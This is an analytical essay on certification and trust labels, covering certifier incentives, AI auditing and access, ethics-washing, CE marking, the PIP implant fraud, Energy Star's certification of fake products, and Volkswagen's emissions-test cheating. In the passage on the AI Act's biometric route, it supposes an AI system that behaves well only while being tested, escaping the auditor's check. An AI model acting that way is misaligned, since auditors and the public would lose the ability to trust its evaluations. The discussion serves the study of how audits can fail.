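So far we have assumed that the certifier is honest and competent. Under applicant-pays certification, the firm being checked chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier's own profit starts to matter.

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri worked out what a certifier with no competitors would choose to tell buyers. In the class of markets the paper covers, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum standard, and it can keep much of the gain from trade.

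A hypothetical market shows why. Products are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, spread evenly across that range, and only the makers know what each is worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Makers of the better half pay it, and the rest sell unlabelled for 25, their average worth. The certifier collects an average of 12.5 per maker in the market. If it instead gives the same stamp to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that unlabelled products are worthless, buyers will pay 50, the market average, for a stamped one. Every maker will then pay a fee of almost 50, so the certifier earns almost four times as much while giving buyers no information. If some products did more harm than good, it would refuse to stamp them, because they would lower the value of the stamp.

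This result depends on makers having no control over quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when makers choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier raises quality in that case, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. This later result is the better guide for AI, because developers decide how much safety work to do. It supports the moderate criticism that labels are better than no information but deliver less than buyers think they are getting.

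A vague label isn't proof of a self-interested certifier either. *Coarse Grades* compares Energy Star, which shows only that an appliance passed, with the compulsory American EnergyGuide label, which gives its exact energy use. When certification is voluntary, a pass-only label can inform the public better than exact scores, because makers who would hide a mediocre score will still apply for a pass.

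Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this requires buyers to know how each certifier works. When certifiers share a mark, buyers may see the same symbol whoever issued it. Suppose the mark is worth 10 to a firm and every certifier charges 4, whether or not the product passes. A strict certifier would pass the firm's product with a probability of 50%, and a lenient one with a probability of 90%. The firm goes to the lenient certifier because it expects to gain 5 there and only 1 from the strict one. The strict certifier loses clients until it relaxes its standards or closes. If buyers knew the difference, and the lenient certifier's mark were therefore worth only 4 to the firm, the firm would expect to lose money there.

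*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more auditing, but it warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping", as it says financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor still wants to be hired next year. Rules elsewhere often flag a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few leading AI companies that an auditor specialising in them may struggle to stay below that threshold.

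AI evaluators, even those that work for free, also depend on the companies for access to each new model. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

To reduce this dependence, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. The paper says there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, so it doesn't recommend any one of them. Even when the applicant pays, certification by an outsider may improve on self-declaration. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than a company's internal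 team.

### When many governments share one mark

A government that owns a national mark bears most of the damage when the mark fails, which is why supporters expect it to inspect. But 27 countries share the EU's marks. Suppose a country with 2% of the common market could spend 10 on extra inspections that would catch bad products and be worth 100 to sellers across the whole market. The country would pay the full 10 and its own sellers would get about 2, so it would inspect only if the total benefit exceeded 500. If fifty such countries all inspected, each would pay 10 and get back 100, but each would do better by leaving the inspections to the other forty-nine.

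Shared reputation can make the problem last. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by what the group has done before. A careful newcomer to a group with a bad name gets little credit for its care, so it has less reason to be careful. A country that tightened its inspections after a scandal might pay for them for years before buyers noticed.

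Sharing a mark has advantages too. *Collective Brand Reputation*, by Nocke and Strausz, models a brand whose quality depends on both local members and one participant active in every market, as with a franchise. Pooling the evidence from all the markets shows more clearly how well the central participant does its job, which strengthens its incentives, while the local members free-ride. For an EU mark, this suggests giving more of the inspection to a central authority. It also suggests that a small country with its own mark, such as Singapore, has an advantage over a small country that shares a large one, because it keeps most of the benefit of protecting its mark, even though that mark is less famous.

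Countries also free-ride less when inspection protects their own residents, because they then have a reason to look for dangerous products regardless of the effect on exports. That reason is strong for toys that choke children but weaker for AI faults that stay hidden.

### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, applied much of this suspicion to the "trustworthy AI" brand while officials were still building it. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. After the guidelines appeared, he called the trustworthy AI story "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*).

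Metzinger's evidence was what he saw in the group. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and by his count only four were philosophers. "Red lines", uses of AI that the group would rule out absolutely, had disappeared from the draft. The statistician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't adopt. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment and endorsed his remark that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time".

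Companies were the largest bloc but held fewer than half the seats, and they weren't responsible for every deletion. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, reports in *No red lines* that two academics on the expert group had threatened to withdraw if the text kept its concerns about long-term risks. Those concerns survived only as a footnote. Some of what Metzinger saw as industry dilution came from scholars disagreeing about which risks were real.

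Metzinger's prediction about regulation has fared badly, at least in Europe. If the guidelines were meant to prevent binding law, they failed, because the AI Act followed, and it even includes some red lines, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring. His defenders could answer that the debate still gave companies several more years before binding law, though it is hard to know how much sooner a law would have come without the guidelines.

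In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, Metzinger called the basic idea behind a European brand exactly right, because ethical technology might put Europe ahead if buyers couldn't trust American and Chinese technology. But he complained that large European companies treated ethical standards as decoration, wanted only voluntary commitments and threatened to leave if governments regulated them. In the diverted-effort model's terms, he wanted governments to raise *q* through law, and he expected companies to lobby for a label that raised only *p*.

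Other critics doubt that trust is the right goal. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, observe that much work on trustworthy AI aims to inspire trust and so increase adoption. But people may have good reason to distrust a system that someone is using against their interests, even if it is well designed. A certificate for a benefits agency's fraud-detection software is little help to claimants if the agency uses the software to find excuses to stop their payments.

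Philosophers who defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" reply that people already speak sensibly of trusting institutions, guide dogs and prostheses. Freiman reviews these defences and a middle position, that trust in AI makes sense if it extends to the people behind the system. Scholars who hold the middle position are still sceptical of efforts "to sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label or brand". They think trust should rest on the democratic culture around a product, which a certifier can't easily inspect.

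### Audit-washing and the reply to it

Audit-washing is the same charge applied to outside checks. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a company can use an inadequate audit to "claim credit without doing the work", and that a bad audit may even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent, in which case the certificate lowers *q*.

*Who Audits the Auditors* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. It found that without clear standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system was audited. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that today's fairness audits mainly make harmful systems look legitimate.

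These works show how audits can mislead, but not how companies would have behaved without audits. A weak audit that finds some faults may be better than none, unless it also persuades a regulator to stop looking. Most of the critics also want better checks. The German Marshall Fund paper sets out what a reliable audit system would have to specify, starting with who does the auditing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed attempt to answer them. It would let auditors choose their own measures, stop companies from watching the tests, and make certificates lapse when the system changes materially. In the diverted-effort model, a test that a firm can't foresee makes the label reward some safety work that it otherwise wouldn't. This is the best reply to the whole case against labels, but it depends on technology that doesn't fully exist. According to the proposal, the top two of its four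 levels of assurance weren't yet feasible in January 2026. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### Where the two cases part

Supporters and critics of trust labels expect different things on five points, and other industries and the first AI seals offer evidence on each:

1. Whether a shared mark disciplines those who use it. Supporters expect governments to guard a mark that their exporters depend on, and critics expect each government to leave inspections to the rest. CE marking is the closest precedent, since national authorities police one mark for the whole EU market.
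2. Whether firms fix the product or the test result. Eco-labels are useful here because outsiders can measure a car's emissions or a fridge's electricity use under ordinary conditions and compare them with the official figure.
3. Whether certifiers refuse firms that pay them. A certifier that almost never refuses anyone may have only good applicants, so the telling evidence is how certified firms behaved afterwards. Privacy and cybersecurity seals have a long enough history to show this.
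4. Whether AI seals check how systems behave, and whether buyers notice the seals. If buyers ignore them, *p* is close to zero, and the labels neither reward safety nor divert much effort from it.
5. Whether governments and companies pay for more than the label requires. Spending of that kind would mean that safety earns something without a certificate, or that some of the people in charge care about it for its own sake.

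## CE marking and whether a shared mark disciplines those who use it

The CE mark appears on products as varied as toasters, toys and petrol pumps. A seller can take a product that carries it into any EU country without a further national check, so the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Products sold on the European market* (2017) compares the mark to a passport. No single government owns it, and each country polices it only within its own borders, even though products sold there may have entered the EU through another country.

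### From the law to the letters on the box

A toaster goes through the system like this:

1. The manufacturer finds out which EU laws apply. CE rules cover 27 groups of products, and a toaster has to satisfy laws on electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and hazardous substances.
2. It decides how to meet them. The laws contain only "essential requirements", for example that an appliance must not give people electric shocks. European standards bodies write harmonised standards with the details, such as how hot a handle may get. A manufacturer that follows them gains a legal presumption that its product complies. It may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the law.
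3. It establishes who has to assess the product. The maker of a toaster may do so itself. For riskier products it has to hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products before they carry the mark.
4. It tests the toaster and compiles a technical file of drawings, risk analysis and test results. Inspectors can demand this file, but shoppers can't.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the toaster meets the rules.
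6. It applies the mark. If a notified body oversees production, that body's four-digit number appears beside the letters.
7. Once the toaster is on sale, national inspectors may buy it, test it and order it off the market. This is market surveillance.

The CE mark is a legal declaration, usually made by the manufacturer, that a product meets EU requirements. It is not an award for quality, and a toaster that barely meets the standard carries the same mark as one that far exceeds it. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2017) writes in a summary of its findings that a CE marking "is not a guarantee that the product in question is safe".

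Official advice encourages shoppers to read too much into the CE marking. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) tells people who want a good barbecue to make sure it has the marking, but also reports how many barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed. A missing mark is a useful warning, because a seller who leaves off a compulsory mark is probably breaking other rules too, but the presence of the mark is much weaker evidence that a product is safe.

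The AI Act copies the CE marking system almost step for step. Once its postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, the developer of software that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to manage the software's risks, test and document it, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, credit and education, the developer will follow a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and no outside body has to review the system before it goes on sale.

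Biometric systems, such as face recognition, have a stricter route. Their developers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, and because the standards are late, the first developers may have to do so. When police or migration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI inside a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, generally goes through that product's own procedure.

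### What laboratories found

National authorities regularly buy products and test them together at the EU's expense. Their 2025 campaign covered 11 types of product, including gas appliances, toys (European Commission, *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference*, 2026) and gadgets (European Commission, *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*). The 2024 campaign included shop scales (European Commission, *EU tests reveal problems with non-automatic weighing instruments sold online*, 2026). The TIC Council, the trade association of testing and certification firms, ran its own tests of household electrical goods in 2022, and Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports the results.

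| Products | Who has to assess them before sale | Tested | Failed in any way | Failed on the product itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas barbecues, stoves and camping cookers | Notified body | 74 | 54 | 31 |
| Radio-controlled and electronic toys | Usually the maker | 88 | 71 | 53 |
| Cheap electronic gadgets | The maker | 173 | 91 | 86 |
| Shop scales sold online | Notified body | 14 | 13 | At least 12 |
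| Household electrical goods (TIC Council) | The maker | 120 | 85 | 85, counting safety warnings |

Some of the figures in the Commission's articles are inconsistent. The headline on gas appliances says two-thirds, but 54 of 74 is 73%. The article on toys gives the 61 samples with faulty markings or instructions as 63% of the total, but 61 of 88 is 69%. Its failures by type of toy add up to 69, which matches neither the 53 nor the 71. The toy figures are therefore only a rough guide.

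A product can fail for something as small as a missing address. Of the 54 gas appliances that failed, 23 did so on documents or markings. When the Commission published, inspectors had rated the risk of 48 of the 54, putting 37 at low risk and five at high or serious risk. About one in fifteen of the appliances tested was therefore known to be dangerous, which is worrying for products that burn gas but far below the 73% that failed. The toys' main fault was that they could disturb other people's radio signals, including those used for navigation.

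Laboratories found too much lead in the gadgets' solder and too much of certain plasticisers in their cables, faults that buyers never discover.

The gadget figures also show that faulty paperwork is a good reason for suspicion, but correct paperwork doesn't reliably indicate compliance. Inspectors found faulty markings or documents on 41 products and excess levels of restricted chemicals in 86. Since 91 failed in at least one way, 36 must have failed in both. That means 88% of the gadgets with faulty paperwork also broke the chemical limits, compared with 38% of the 132 whose paperwork was in order. For the scales, correct markings were almost useless as a guide to compliance, since 12 of the 14 had them and at least 11 of those 12 failed a test.

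These rates don't apply to CE-marked products in general, because inspectors tend to buy what they already suspect and the gadgets cost €10 on average. The TIC Council's sample is more representative, because its buyers picked products, including well-known brands, at random from shop shelves in seven countries. An outside laboratory judged 28 of the 120 products dangerous enough to cause fires, serious injury or loss of property. The council reported that results had got worse since its studies of 2012 to 2017.

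Its members sell third-party certification, though, and Nemko is itself a testing firm. All 120 products were self-declared, so the study could not compare them with independently certified ones. The Commission's tests give little support to the idea that outside checks solve the problem. EU law already requires a notified body to approve the design of gas appliances and shop scales, and those products did no better than the self-declared ones. Some sellers may have skipped the approval, and others may have changed the product after it. Either way, the requirement did not ensure that the products on sale had passed an outside check.

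### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

A notified body can do much of what its contract requires and still miss a fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and issued a design certificate in March 2004. TÜV was not hired to test the implants, and it says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it "never tested" them and certified the quality system, as EU rules required.

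From October 2002, PIP filled implants with its own unapproved gel instead of the Nusil gel specified in the design file. TÜV announced its visits in advance. Before each one, employees hid the barrels of home-made gel on their employer's orders, according to law professors writing in the Observatoire des Contentieux du Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Responsabilité médicale et produits de santé défectueux* (2025). The professors count 16 interventions by TÜV between 1997 and 2010. PIP also deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database.

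PIP did not invent purchases of the approved gel, so the database showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and did not act on the gap.

The French health products agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP in 2001, accepted the company's answers to the problems it found, and left the routine checks to TÜV, which did not send it the annual reports. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* describes how the fraud came out. Surgeons reported more ruptured implants in 2008 and 2009, one of them wrote to the agency repeatedly without getting a reply, and an informant denounced the company. Inspectors found the wrong gel in March 2010, more than seven years after PIP began using it.

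Estimates of the number of women with PIP implants vary widely. *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, gives a figure of 300,000 and reports that about a quarter of the implants later removed had ruptured. French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think that even a surprise inspection would have caught such an elaborate fraud. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded the opposite, because employees hid the gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. The court's argument is stronger because it rests on how the concealment worked, whereas AFSSAPS was explaining its own failure to visit. The agency nevertheless recommended more surprise inspections, in which inspectors would compare the raw materials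 bought with the products made.

### Whether the certifier was at fault

PIP went bankrupt, so the women sued TÜV. The central legal question was how thoroughly a notified body must check a manufacturer. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) explains how the EU's Court of Justice answered it in case C-219/15. A German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that a proper inspection of PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the industrial gel. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps if they have evidence that a device may break the rules. The court added that their work is meant to protect patients, and left national law to decide when they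 owe damages.

Under the ruling, a certifier's duty to investigate depends on the clues it has, so a certifier that looks at less will have fewer clues and a weaker duty. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* points out that TÜV ran into trouble in France because it said it had checked the raw-material records but missed the discrepancy in them. An auditor who never opened the purchasing database would have been in a safer legal position.

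Courts in different countries disagreed when they applied the same EU rule to the same audits. TÜV Rheinland says that more than 240 German decisions went in its favour, the last of which became final in 2023, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in July 2015, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The Toulon court held TÜV liable again in a second case in January 2017, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 judgment.

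Three appeal courts then reached different conclusions in 2021. Versailles cleared TÜV in January. In February, Aix-en-Provence this time found it liable and admitted 13,456 women's claims, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In May, the Paris court held it liable only from September 2006, when, in the court's view, the evidence should have prompted further checks. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) gives the company's objections.

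In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV was at fault. It agreed that a year without any purchases of the approved gel was an obvious anomaly, which should have led TÜV to visit without warning. But it set aside the order on damages, because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although by their own findings the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have spotted it only in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments could be appealed, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

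Other French cases have continued to go against the certifier. Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that a court ordered TÜV in January 2024 to compensate 605 of 1,319 women. *France Trends and Developments* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) reports that the Cour de cassation confirmed in January and June 2024 that the certifier can be liable for failing to make the inspections that might have exposed the defect. So a notified body that misses a fraud may face a large bill in France and none in Germany, although its certificate gives access to both markets.

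### What the EU changed afterwards

The EU replaced its medical device rules in 2017, and parts of the new regulation seem to respond directly to what went wrong at PIP. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without notice at least once every five years and test samples during the audit. For devices in the highest risk class, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP's gel in 2004.

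This is the best evidence in the CE record that governments guard a shared mark after a public failure, but it was slow. The EU had begun revising the old rules in 2008, before the fraud came to light, and the new ones took effect only in 2021. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain certificates under the new rules, partly because notified bodies could not keep up. France had only one notified body for these rules until April 2024, according to ANSM, the successor to AFSSAPS. Stricter duties and the threat of lawsuits make certifiers more careful, but they also make the work less attractive.

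The AI Act's route for biometric systems resembles the older arrangement. The notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, then returns for periodic audits. It may run its own tests, and it can obtain the trained model itself if it has exhausted other reasonable means of checking. The Act does not oblige it to make surprise audits or to test samples during them. An AI developer could do what PIP did and show the auditor one version while selling another. The equivalent of counting the gel would be to confirm that customers use the version the auditor examined. That check takes little effort, but it would not help with a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it, because both versions would be the same.

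### Who has a reason to protect the mark

Governments act after a scandal, but their routine policing is weaker. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that each country decides how strict to be, that sellers can choose where to enter the market, and that national inspectors make uneven use of the databases for sharing their findings. Five Dutch inspectorates shared the work, spent only a very small part of their budgets on it, and couldn't say how large a market they were supposed to watch. The court also counted an average of 800 notifications a year about products that carried the mark and broke EU rules, but this figure depends on how hard inspectors look as well as on how many such products there are.

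All of this fits the prediction that countries will free-ride on a shared reputation, but it isn't proof, because governments also underfund many inspectorates whose work benefits only their own residents.

The joint campaigns suggest that free-riding can be overcome. Small countries take part when the EU pays. Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg bought toys for the 2025 tests, while Germany bought gadgets instead. But only 12 of the 27 member states joined each of the two tests, and a sample of 88 toys is too small to deter many manufacturers. When the Commission published the results, authorities had banned the sale of 22 of the 71 toys that failed and asked for changes to seven.

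The Commission also published failure rates that reflect badly on its own mark, which counts against the argument that a label's owner will avoid looking for hidden faults. But its officials say that the campaigns protect consumers from dangerous goods and honest businesses from competitors who dodge the rules, not that the CE brand is in danger. They are probably right not to worry about the brand. Selling a toy in Europe without the mark is illegal, so a toymaker needs it whatever parents think of it. Bad products therefore don't reduce the mark's value as a way into the market, and no manufacturer loses sales when a competitor discredits it.

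CE marking is therefore a poor example of a brand whose users discipline one another. Having someone nearby to hold responsible seems to discipline them instead. Of the 69 gadgets that inspectors bought online, 49 (71%) broke the chemical limits, compared with 37 of the 104 from physical shops (36%). The same law covered both groups, but a shop has an address and stock that inspectors can seize. Shops may also carry better brands, so accountability may not explain the whole gap.

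These tests don't show whether the rules behind the mark made products safer, because there are no comparable products from a Europe without CE marking. Limits on lead may well have greatly reduced the amount in solder, even if many cheap gadgets still exceed the limits, and supporters of the AI Act can reasonably hope for a similar effect.

How much the CE mark disciplines AI developers will depend on market surveillance, since most high-risk systems will reach customers on the basis of the developer's own assessment. The AI Act lets national authorities demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. But bias in hiring software is harder to test for than lead in a gadget. An inspector can buy the gadget for €10 and pay a laboratory to check it against a numerical legal limit. To test the software, inspectors would need access to the system as an employer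 has configured it, a large set of realistic applications, and an agreed limit on how much results may differ between groups.

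## Eco-labels and whether firms improve the product or the test result

A fridge is much easier to check than hiring software. It does one job and runs day and night, and a laboratory can express its electricity use as a single figure. Labels on fridges and cars are therefore a favourable test of the case for trust labels, because if labels make firms improve their products anywhere, they should do so here.

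### What energy labels did to the fridges people bought

Shops in the EU have had to show an energy label on new fridges since 1995, with grades that originally ran from A (most efficient) to G (least). The label's effect is hard to isolate, because fridges were improving anyway and the EU also bans the least efficient models.

*How effective are EU minimum energy performance standards and energy labels* (Schleich, Durand and Brugger, 2021) tracks fridge sales in eight EU countries from 2007 to 2017. The EU tightened its minimum standards in 2010 and revised the label in 2011, giving the grades above A (A+, A++ and A+++) their own places on the scale. The market share of fridges rated A+ or better was already growing by 5 to 10 percentage points a year, and the two measures together added another 15 to 38 points, depending on the country. Because the measures came so close together, the study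 can't separate the effect of the label from that of the standards.

*The impact of EU's energy labeling policy* (2019) used monthly Danish sales data from 2005 to 2017 and found that sales of high-efficiency fridges and freezers rose by 55% when the EU announced the new label. Few shoppers could have seen the label by then, so manufacturers and shops probably responded before shoppers did.

The EU had to change the label again in 2021. It had banned new class A fridges in 2012, so A+ had become the lowest grade a new fridge could legally have, and Schleich and colleagues warn that shoppers may have mistaken it for a top grade. The new label went back to a scale of A to G, and the EU left A empty to give manufacturers something to aim for.

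Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, studied that change in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. Once they had allowed for size and features, the average electricity use of the fridges people bought fell by 3.3% to 4.2% between March 2021 and the end of 2022. They don't credit the label with this fall. To isolate its effect, they modelled how shoppers choose and simulated three policies:

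| Simulated policy | Belgium | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label on the fridges already in shops | −1.8% | −0.7% | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| Subsidy for efficient fridges, tax on inefficient ones | −4.7% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −1.8% |
| Ban on the two lowest grades | −12.7% | −15.5% | −9.6% | −13.5% |

The ban would also have raised prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. The label simulation assumes that manufacturers keep selling the same fridges, so it leaves out whether a label would lead them to design better ones, which is the question that matters most here.

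### Why products cluster at the threshold

American data show that response directly. Energy Star, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1992, is a voluntary pass-or-fail label. To qualify, a large fridge had to use at least 10% less electricity than the legal maximum until 2004, 15% less until April 2008 and 20% less after that.

*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) plots the efficiency of full-size fridges on sale in the United States from 2003. The models bunched at the legal minimum and at the Energy Star threshold, and few were much more efficient than Energy Star required. The same manufacturers sold fridges at both levels, so the label distinguished between products but told buyers little about which firms were careful.

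The label did improve fridges. The EPA announced each new pass mark a year ahead. Manufacturers used that year to launch models that met it, and later dropped models that didn't. In April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 models in one large retailer's range lost the label. By manufacturers' own measurements, models that met the 2008 mark used about 504 kilowatt-hours a year on average and models that never qualified used 615, even though the certified models were slightly larger.

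Manufacturers had a good commercial reason to stop at the Energy Star threshold. Houde estimates that the label raised a fridge's price by 1% to 6%. A manufacturer that improves a model from 19% below the legal maximum for energy use to 20% below earns that premium, but going on to 25% earns nothing more from shoppers who look only for the star. Only some shoppers check running costs on the compulsory EnergyGuide label and would reward the extra improvement. In the diverted-effort model, a label draws work away from qualities that a certifier can't record, but Energy Star also stops rewarding improvements in the quality it measures once a model qualifies.

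Firms could also choose features that raised the limit, because the legal maximum and the Energy Star limit are both higher for large fridges and for those with ice makers. Suppose the law allows a small fridge 500 kilowatt-hours a year and a large one 650. The large one earns the star at 520, although it uses more electricity than any legal small fridge. Of the models that met the 2008 Energy Star limit, 71% had an ice maker, compared with 40% of those that never qualified. Some of that difference arises because richer buyers like both the star and the extras.

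Houde's simulations of the American market give different answers on whether manufacturers would have built better fridges without the Energy Star label. In an early draft, *Bunching with the Stars* (2013), Houde judged that Energy Star "performs surprisingly well" on economic efficiency. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (2018), Houde found that without the label more models would just meet the legal minimum, but a small share would go far enough beyond the Energy Star line to raise the overall energy efficiency on offer. That result depends on enough shoppers responding to running costs on their own. Nobody has observed the market without the label, so these simulations leave the label's net effect open, though the bunching itself is not in doubt.

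A pass mark can therefore produce real improvement if somebody keeps raising it. But the prospect of a higher mark also gives manufacturers a reason to hold back, since a regulator that sees a model far above the mark learns that the mark could be higher. Houde mentions this as a possible reason why very efficient fridges are scarce, along with the lack of reward for exceeding the mark.

### How Energy Star certified a petrol-powered alarm clock

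For most of its history, Energy Star took manufacturers' figures on trust. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this between June 2009 and March 2010. It set up four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products that didn't exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

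One of the 15 was a petrol-powered clock radio called "Black Gold", which was the size of a small generator. An automated system handled the application, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. Another was an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. When the claimed efficiency of a dehumidifier looked too high, staff emailed the company to ask it to confirm the figure, and it did. Real companies asked to buy from two of the fake firms because Energy Star listed them as partners.

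Four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Staff rejected a fan and a light bulb after contacting the outside verifiers. They approved the air cleaner without asking for the safety file that its form required, and they never gave an answer on a string of decorative lights. Outside verification therefore worked when officials contacted the verifier, but the form alone didn't make them do so. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter cheating, but the warning on the forms cited the wrong part of US law.

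The investigators were lying, so their test shows how easily a fraudster could get the label but gives little evidence of how many real companies got it dishonestly. The EPA and the Department of Energy, which ran the programme together, replied that they tested some products after sale and that companies checked each other's. GAO didn't test those controls. There was some evidence that companies did check each other's products, since complaints from competitors had led the Department of Energy to challenge how LG measured the electricity use of some of its fridges. The department ordered LG to remove the label from those fridges by January 2010, and LG was fighting it in court over the test method.

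Energy Star gives rivals a reason to check each other's claims, which the CE mark does not. The label is voluntary and lets a product sell for a few per cent more, so a manufacturer gains when a competitor wrongly holding the label loses it. But a rival can check a claim only if it has a laboratory and the quality is measurable.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Cars must pass an emissions test before they can be sold in the United States, and the test always follows the same procedure. Volkswagen wrote software to detect it. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel helped identify a test because it doesn't turn when a car is driven on rollers in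 a laboratory. The software switched on the full emission controls during a test and reduced them in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, at up to 40 times the standard.

The discovery began outside the government, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what European diesels emitted on real roads. The researchers put portable analysers on a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. All three models had passed in the laboratory, but on most routes the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW generally stayed within it.

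The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits this work with prompting the two agencies to investigate. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for an update that did little good. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States (The Washington Times, 2015), and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The oldest affected American cars were 2009 models, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*, so the deception had lasted about six years.

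More frequent laboratory tests wouldn't have caught it, and neither would an independent laboratory, because the car would have passed any test that followed the official procedure.

### Why official CO2 figures drifted away from the road

European carmakers achieved a smaller version of the same result, mostly legally. A car's official CO2 figure appears on its efficiency label, determines its tax in many countries and counts towards the maker's EU target. Until 2017 the figure came from a 20-minute laboratory test with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 km/h.

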